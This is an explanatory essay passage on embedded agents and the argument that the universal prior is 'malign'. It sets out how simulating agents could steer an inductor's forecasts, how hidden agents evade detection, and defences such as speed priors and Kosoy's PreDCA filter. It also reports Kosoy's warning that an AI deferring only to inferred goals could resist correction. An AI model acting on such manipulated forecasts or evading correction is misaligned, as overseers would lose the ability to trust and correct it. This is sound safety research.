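The saving also lowers the upper limit on the agent's total prediction loss, in this example from about 2,000 bits to 1,020. But the paper cautions that actual losses may be far below these limits, and that the joint prior predicts more slowly in universes with less similarity than expected under that prior. Averaged over all universes, the joint prior does at least as well as its separated version, but this average is weighted by the joint prior itself, so it isn't evidence that the agents we actually meet are like us.

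Whether Ann should cooperate depends on which decision theory she follows. Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence about Ben's, and recommends the action she would be most pleased to learn she had taken. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, and recommends defecting even against an exact copy. The paper chooses the evidential theory because it opens new routes to cooperation and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason would persuade a causal theorist, who would reply that Ben already has his program and that Ann can't change it by defecting.

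The framework also needs what the paper calls a grain of uncertainty. The agent must give positive probability to every action it could take after any history, because it can't condition on an action it considers impossible. This is easy to satisfy by including a universe in which everything happens at random. A grain of truth is much harder to satisfy, since the true universe now contains the agent itself, and changing the agent's prior changes its behaviour and therefore the truth. Applying Solomonoff's mixture to actions and observations together fails because the agent's own behaviour again falls outside the class. The paper solves this by extending reflective oracles to whole universes. As an alternative, it introduces a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can use, and proves that one exists.

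An agent's model of its own behaviour can also replace much of its planning. The agent can look one step ahead and assume that it will then act as its self-model predicts, instead of working out the best action for every possible future. As the self-model learns that the agent improves on its habits at every step, it starts to predict these improvements too. Under additional assumptions, the agent's behaviour approaches that of an agent with unlimited planning.

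Since cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma isn't a Nash equilibrium, the paper defines new kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others, and these beliefs correctly predict how the game is played. An embedded equilibrium is the objective version, in which each strategy is best given the similarities that really exist between the agents. In repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, but they reach an embedded equilibrium only under further conditions. Where agents make private observations or don't know their rewards, the paper proves convergence only to a weaker, correlated form of the subjective equilibrium.

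Agents in a subjective equilibrium need not cooperate or actually be similar. Two agents can satisfy the definition if they both defect and each believes that its own choice is no evidence about the other's. Two agents can also satisfy it if they cooperate because each believes the other is a copy of itself, even if their programs have little in common. As long as Ann and Ben both cooperate, their predictions are correct, and they never observe what Ben does in a round when Ann defects. If she defected once, she might find that Ben had cooperated anyway, and get 3 points instead of 2.

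## Agents that shape the evidence or the prior

When Ann tosses a coin to avoid being outguessed in matching pennies, an observer who sees only her moves sees a random sequence. The hypothesis that a coin produced it predicts as well as any hypothesis about a player who wants to win, so Ann has removed the evidence that would have revealed her as an agent. An agent might also affect the inference by existing inside one of the hypotheses that a universal inductor uses to make forecasts.

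### Agents that avoid notice

Biehl and Polani, who used gzip to look for goals, granted that a completely random sequence could conceal a goal. An agent that avoids notice could likewise show no behaviour at all. In both cases the record is equally probable with or without the agent, so it can't change the odds that the agent is there.

Suppose a wood has a 1/2 chance of containing a wildcat, and half of all wildcats hide too well for a search party to find. If a thorough search finds nothing, the probability of a wildcat falls to 1/3. Repeating the search leaves it at 1/3, because the first search already ruled out every wildcat that a search could find. Any remaining disagreement about the wildcat has to be settled by the prior. Adding a hidden agent to a hypothesis usually makes it longer without saving any bits in describing the evidence, which makes the agent less probable. But a prior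 can also favour agents that nobody will observe, as it did with the islanders whose absence took 200 bits to specify.

### Chaitin's theorem

An observer might hope to prove that a record contains no pattern at all. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that such proofs are impossible beyond a fixed level of complexity. Take any system of axioms whose proofs a program can check and which proves nothing false about complexity. There is a number L such that the system can't prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. The argument resembles the one that K is uncomputable:

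1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity above L, and then prints that string.
2. The program has to contain the axioms, a proof checker and the number L. If the axioms and the checker take 10,000 bits, and L takes about 30, the program is about 10,030 bits long.
3. Let L be 11,000. If the program ever found a proof, it would print a string that, according to the proof, no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print. The program is shorter than that, so the proof would be false, and the system has no false proofs of this kind. The search therefore never succeeds.

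Nearly every string of a million bits has a complexity far above 11,000 bits. The observer can know this without being able to prove it for any particular string. Adding axioms helps very little, because it raises L by only about as many bits as the new axioms take to state.

A failed search for a pattern therefore never proves that none exists, but it can rule out patterns that are both short and quick to compute. For example, an observer could run every program of up to 40 bits, about two trillion programs, for a million steps each and find that none prints the record. A goal that is short to state but takes a lot of planning to pursue could still have produced the record.

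The theorem does not support the suspicion that there is a hidden agent, because it applies equally to a record of real coin tosses. Even a proof of randomness would not have ruled out an agent, since Ann is an agent and her moves really are random.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that the universal prior is "malign", meaning that agents inside its hypotheses could steer an inductor's forecasts for their own ends. Mark Xu gives a fuller exposition in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The argument runs as follows:

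1. Some very short programs describe whole universes. The universal prior ignores running time, so these programs can run for as long as they like without losing weight.
2. In some of these universes, agents evolve and come to control vast computing power.
3. The agents work out the laws of their universe and find that they are simple. They conclude that programs describing their universe have appreciable weight in the universal prior. Such a program must also read its output from somewhere in that universe, such as one cell at regular intervals, and the agents take control of the places that a short program would be likely to read.
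4. They simulate other worlds, look for someone who is using the universal prior to make an important decision, and write that person's observations to the places they control. The program then fits the inductor's data and keeps its weight.
5. When the decision comes, they write whatever will lead to the outcome they prefer. If programs like theirs hold much of the remaining weight, the inductor's forecast moves in that direction.

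Xu illustrates the output channel with a program that simulates our universe and, from 2100, outputs a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People who could move iron to the Moon would control the program's predictions. This program is too complicated to have much weight, so agents who wanted influence would look for channels that take fewer bits to specify.

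The prior is a mathematical sum over what these programs would output, including the agents' choices, so nobody has to run the programs.

### Counting the bits

Xu estimates how long the agents' program would have to be, using Conway's Game of Life as their physics. In contests to write the shortest code, programmers have specified the game's rules in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life could develop and 2 for the rule that reads the output. With the shortest version of the rules, the total is 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and he gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8-byte figure relies on a guess that a pattern in an 8-by-8 square could lead to intelligent life.

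The direct hypothesis consists of our laws of physics, the starting conditions, and a pointer to the camera that supplies the inductor's data. Let its length be D bits. The agents have to single out the same data among everything they might imitate. Suppose they weight possible streams of data by the universal prior, but consider only streams that someone feeds to a universal inductor for an important decision. If such streams make up a fraction 2^−s of the prior, each becomes 2^s times more probable. With u bits for the agents' universe and output channel, their hypothesis has a total length of

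u + D − s.

The hypothesis that includes the agents is shorter than the direct hypothesis if s, the number of bits the agents save by aiming at the right kind of target, is greater than u, the number of bits it takes to describe them. This can hold even if the agents have no simpler account of our physics than we do.

It is unclear whether they can. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a reference machine that suits the agents, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Together these factors contribute 30 to 40 bits, which would leave a 128-bit hypothesis about 90 bits behind. The rest of s must come from the rarity of universal inductors among all the things a program could describe. Xu puts the information that someone is using the prior, for an important decision and on a particular machine, at a million bytes or more, and admits that the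 estimate is somewhat circular. If a thousandth of that counted towards s, it would add 8,000 bits, enough to offset the description length of the longest universe in his range. The argument's plausibility depends on this figure, which nobody can reliably estimate.

A calculation by Wei Dai, which Cole Wyeth quotes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), avoids comparing different physics. Suppose that the real world and the agents' world have the same laws P. The two hypotheses then have lengths

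K(P) + K(start of our world | P) + K(location of our planet)

and

K(P) + K(start of the agents' world | P) + K(location of one simulation).

If these are about equal and the agents run a trillion simulations, the simulated planets together outweigh the real one by a trillion to one, or 40 bits. This assumes that civilisations commonly become able to run such simulations and want to.

Wyeth had previously rejected the argument because the agents' pointer must also pick out a planet. He now thinks that most of that pointer needs no extra bits, because the agents care only about decision makers. A universal inductor doesn't initially assume that its data come from a reasoner. The data could equally come from inside a star or from a cloud of dust, so the direct hypothesis needs extra bits to specify that the sensor is attached to a brain or a robot. Wyeth isn't sure that this takes more bits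 than specifying the agents' physics.

### Whether the agents could know enough

Nobody can use the universal prior, as Neth objected. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist uses this point against the malign-prior argument. Agents inside a program can't compute the prior or simulate anyone who uses it. At most, they can simulate people who use a computable approximation. But any approximation good enough for practical use would give more weight to programs that answer quickly, and a program that must run a whole universe before it predicts anything is extremely slow. The agents can therefore influence the true prior but can't work out the effects, and they would have hardly any influence on the approximations they can study.

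Their simulation would also fall behind their own universe. If they simulate a person whose inductor runs the program for their universe, the simulation contains a slower copy of that universe, which contains a still slower copy, and so on. According to nostalgebraist, by the time the simulation reaches the moment when the inductor reads their output, that moment is far in their own past and they can no longer change it.

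One reply compares the agents to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and use this to gain influence, without simulating the government and the other nine experts. This answers the objection that the agents would need an exact simulation, and nostalgebraist accepts that they might reason ahead of a slow one. But he doubts that the argument still holds for approximations. In some physical systems, a tiny effect changes the overall behaviour as long as it isn't exactly zero. For example, a model that leaves out the thin layer of slow air next to an aircraft's wing gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. He suspects that a prior containing agents who reason about that same prior is similarly sensitive. The work on reflective oracles gives some reason to take this seriously, since it took a special construction to prove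 that the beliefs of players who predict one another were consistent.

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* mainly objects that the agents don't know their own output channel. The output rule has no effect on what happens in their universe, so they can't discover it, however clever they are. Suppose the program has 80 places in its instructions where it might output a 0, output a 1 or do nothing. There are then 3^80 possible rules, and the probability of guessing the right one is 2^−127. That penalty alone would double the length of Xu's 128-bit universe.

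Christiano replies in the same discussion that the agents needn't guess the whole rule. They can ignore rules that output gibberish or read something beyond their control, and write the same message to many likely channels at once, such as the highest-energy events in their universe. The direct hypothesis also needs an output rule, and one that reads a particular camera is very specific. In a universe that runs on the Game of Life, it would have to decode the magnetism of a hard drive from the states of a vast number of moving cells. The outcome depends on whether rules that read this camera get more total weight than rules that read something the agents could control. Christiano is confident that they get less, though he grants the camera two small advantages, since it comes earlier in history and there are fewer other things to read. He is right that not knowing the exact rule doesn't by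 itself defeat the agents. But neither side calculates the two weights, so his confidence rests on intuition about which output rules are simple.

### Why the agents would bother

Simulating other worlds uses computing power that the agents could use for things they value. Xu answers that finding out how others use the prior takes a largely fixed amount of resources, and the influence may extend over many universes. Agents with a lot of computing power might also need only a small fraction of it to simulate our universe.

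The argument needs only a small chance that such a civilisation would try. A 1 per cent probability of trying adds only log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits to its hypothesis. Christiano's critic objects that sensible agents don't toss coins to decide whether to pursue something they value slightly, and that every departure from sensible behaviour adds bits. Christiano answers that agents who want influence have other options, and would toss coins only if they had nothing better.

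Xu doubts that groups of agents with different goals would cancel out each other's influence, because weight falls exponentially with program length, and a single simple universe could dominate any given machine's prior. Even if 100 universes had equal weight, each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and still expect a hundredth of the gains.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system that would predict by weighing explanations of its data, and argues that explanations with hidden agendas would receive less weight. Adding ten bits of instructions for an agent to a causal model lowers the model's prior probability by a factor of 1,024, and any effort the agent spends on scheming makes the model's predictions less precise. Xu considers a similar objection, that a program that predicts faithfully and then turns hostile must be longer than one that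 stays faithful. He replies that the program contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the agents who arise there decide when to stop being accurate. The length penalty works in a model made of a few simple causal mechanisms, where an agent has to be added explicitly, but not against a hypothesis whose agents evolved.

The agents' influence is limited, because the dominance bound caps the inductor's extra loss at the length of the direct hypothesis. Suppose that length is a million bits, and each misleading forecast gives the truth a probability of one in a thousand, which adds about ten bits of loss. The inductor can then make at most about 100,000 such forecasts. Wyeth adds that the agents would choose to interfere at moments that take few bits to describe. Such moments become rare over time, so the inductor should eventually learn that nobody is interfering. He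 concedes that this could take many years, and a few bad forecasts at the right moments might be all the agents wanted.

### Priors that charge for computing time

A speed prior offers some defence, because the agents' universe has to run long enough for them to evolve, develop science and run simulations before its output is useful. If each doubling of the running time adds a penalty of one bit, even 10^60 steps add only about 200 bits. This would eliminate agents with a lead of 40 bits but not those with a lead of several thousand. The direct hypothesis also has to simulate a universe, so it is penalised too, and only the difference between the two penalties matters.

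A stricter method excludes every program that exceeds a fixed running time. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one reader points out that this usually excludes our own universe too, because its physics is so slow to compute. The programs that remain are compact predictors, and one of them might be an efficient learning method with its own prior. Xu mentions a related argument by Evan Hubinger that a program that is fast overall may still run slower programs inside it, because searching for a fast component can take longer than using a slow one. Penalizing running time makes it harder to fit a universe inside a hypothesis, but a smaller agent could still fit. Another reader of Wyeth's essay replied that a limited inductor keeps a version of the dominance bound, which caps its total loss compared with any program within the limits. The first reader answered that a program with goals could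 choose when to cause the loss that the bound allows.

Xu also considers choosing the reference machine at random, or from very precise historical data. Agents who couldn't predict the choice would lose the 20 to 30 bits they gain from aiming at users of a convenient machine. This approach helps only if the agents can't simulate the history precisely, and if agents in different universes can't coordinate to collectively cover all the machines.

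### Whether the argument depends on Solomonoff

In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024), David Matolcsi imagines an honest and very intelligent forecasting machine, the Oracle. Its makers ask whether their president will be glad, ten years later, to have fought a neighbouring alien civilisation or to have given in to its territorial demands. The Oracle notices that simulating an Oracle at such a moment takes few resources, so most Oracles that face this question are probably in simulations. It concludes that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' and would reward advice to give in by showing a satisfied president. It therefore predicts that the president will be glad to have given in, although by any normal calculation the humans would win the war and be glad they fought.

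This is an ordinary simulation argument, which infers from the number of simulated observers that one is probably simulated. In an infinite universe these numbers are undefined, so observers must be weighted somehow. According to Matolcsi, Solomonoff's prior serves only to supply the weights. Matolcsi's simulators gain weight by running many copies, whereas Christiano's can gain it by running a single copy in a place that takes few bits to describe.

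Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for probabilities when choosing an action. Suppose the Oracle has a 0.999 probability of being simulated, but the choice matters a million times more if it isn't. The real case then carries about a thousand times as much weight in the decision. Weighing the stakes this way protects the decision if they really are that unequal, but it doesn't help someone who just wants an accurate forecast.

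Kosoy also denies that the problem is specific to Solomonoff induction. In a review posted under Xu's essay, she says it requires a reasoner that prefers simple explanations, has hypotheses about its own actions and observations, and is intelligent enough to work out which civilisations would simulate it. She gives the example of a being that wizards summon to save their world. The world's laws are simple, and a simulation wouldn't explain them any better. But the being wonders why it is the summoned one and not a milkmaid or a random clump of water, and simulators who care only about the summoned one would explain that.

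On this account the agents gain their advantage from the bits needed to point to one observer. Wyeth likewise compares the argument to a case for a creator, in which a thinker is surprised to be a thinker and not a rock, and infers a creator who takes an interest in thinkers. He believes that the surprise is misplaced, since anything that makes inferences about our universe must be a reasoner inside it, but that the argument would influence a universal inductor because it does not represent itself as a machine in the world it predicts. He still guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

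### Discarding hypotheses with hostile creators

One of Wyeth's readers suggested that a reasoner could refuse to be influenced, in which case the simulators would gain nothing by trying. Another replied that a reasoner has to act on some beliefs, and that a malign hypothesis would look like any other belief about the world. The reasoner would need a further belief to conclude that the hypothesis was malign.

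Kosoy's PreDCA proposal tries to remove such hypotheses before the AI acts on them. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies its precursors, the agents that could have prevented its code from running. If the AI is in a simulation, the simulators could have chosen not to run it, so they should be among the precursors. A classifier sorts the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant, and the AI discards any hypothesis with a malign precursor. It then infers what to do from the goals of the human precursors in the remaining hypotheses. The classifier must distinguish simulators from distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth, because those aliens may also appear in the true hypothesis.

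Kosoy also hopes that her framework removes much of the agents' advantage from the start, because it describes the world from outside and doesn't privilege the AI's viewpoint. She conjectures that an AI and its user would reach compatible beliefs if they share a world, can each see what the other sees and start from similar priors. The AI would then take a simulation seriously only if the user also had reason to. She hasn't proved this, and the theorem might also require the two to have similar goals. That would make the reasoning circular, because the AI needs those beliefs to learn the user's goals.

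If a hypothesis makes it certain that simulators create the AI, those simulators could escape detection because of the known gap in the definition of a precursor. Kosoy has no concrete plan for the classifier, which would need knowledge from outside computer science. She also warns that once the AI is confident it has identified its user, it will defer to that person only as far as the goals it has inferred require, so a misclassification could be hard to correct. She suggests that better tools for inspecting the AI's internal workings would reduce this danger.

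The filter can also reject a hypothesis because of the agents it contains, however well it predicts. If hostile simulators really had created the AI, the filter would discard the true hypothesis, and the AI's beliefs would no longer contain a grain of truth, meaning a nonzero probability on the true hypothesis.
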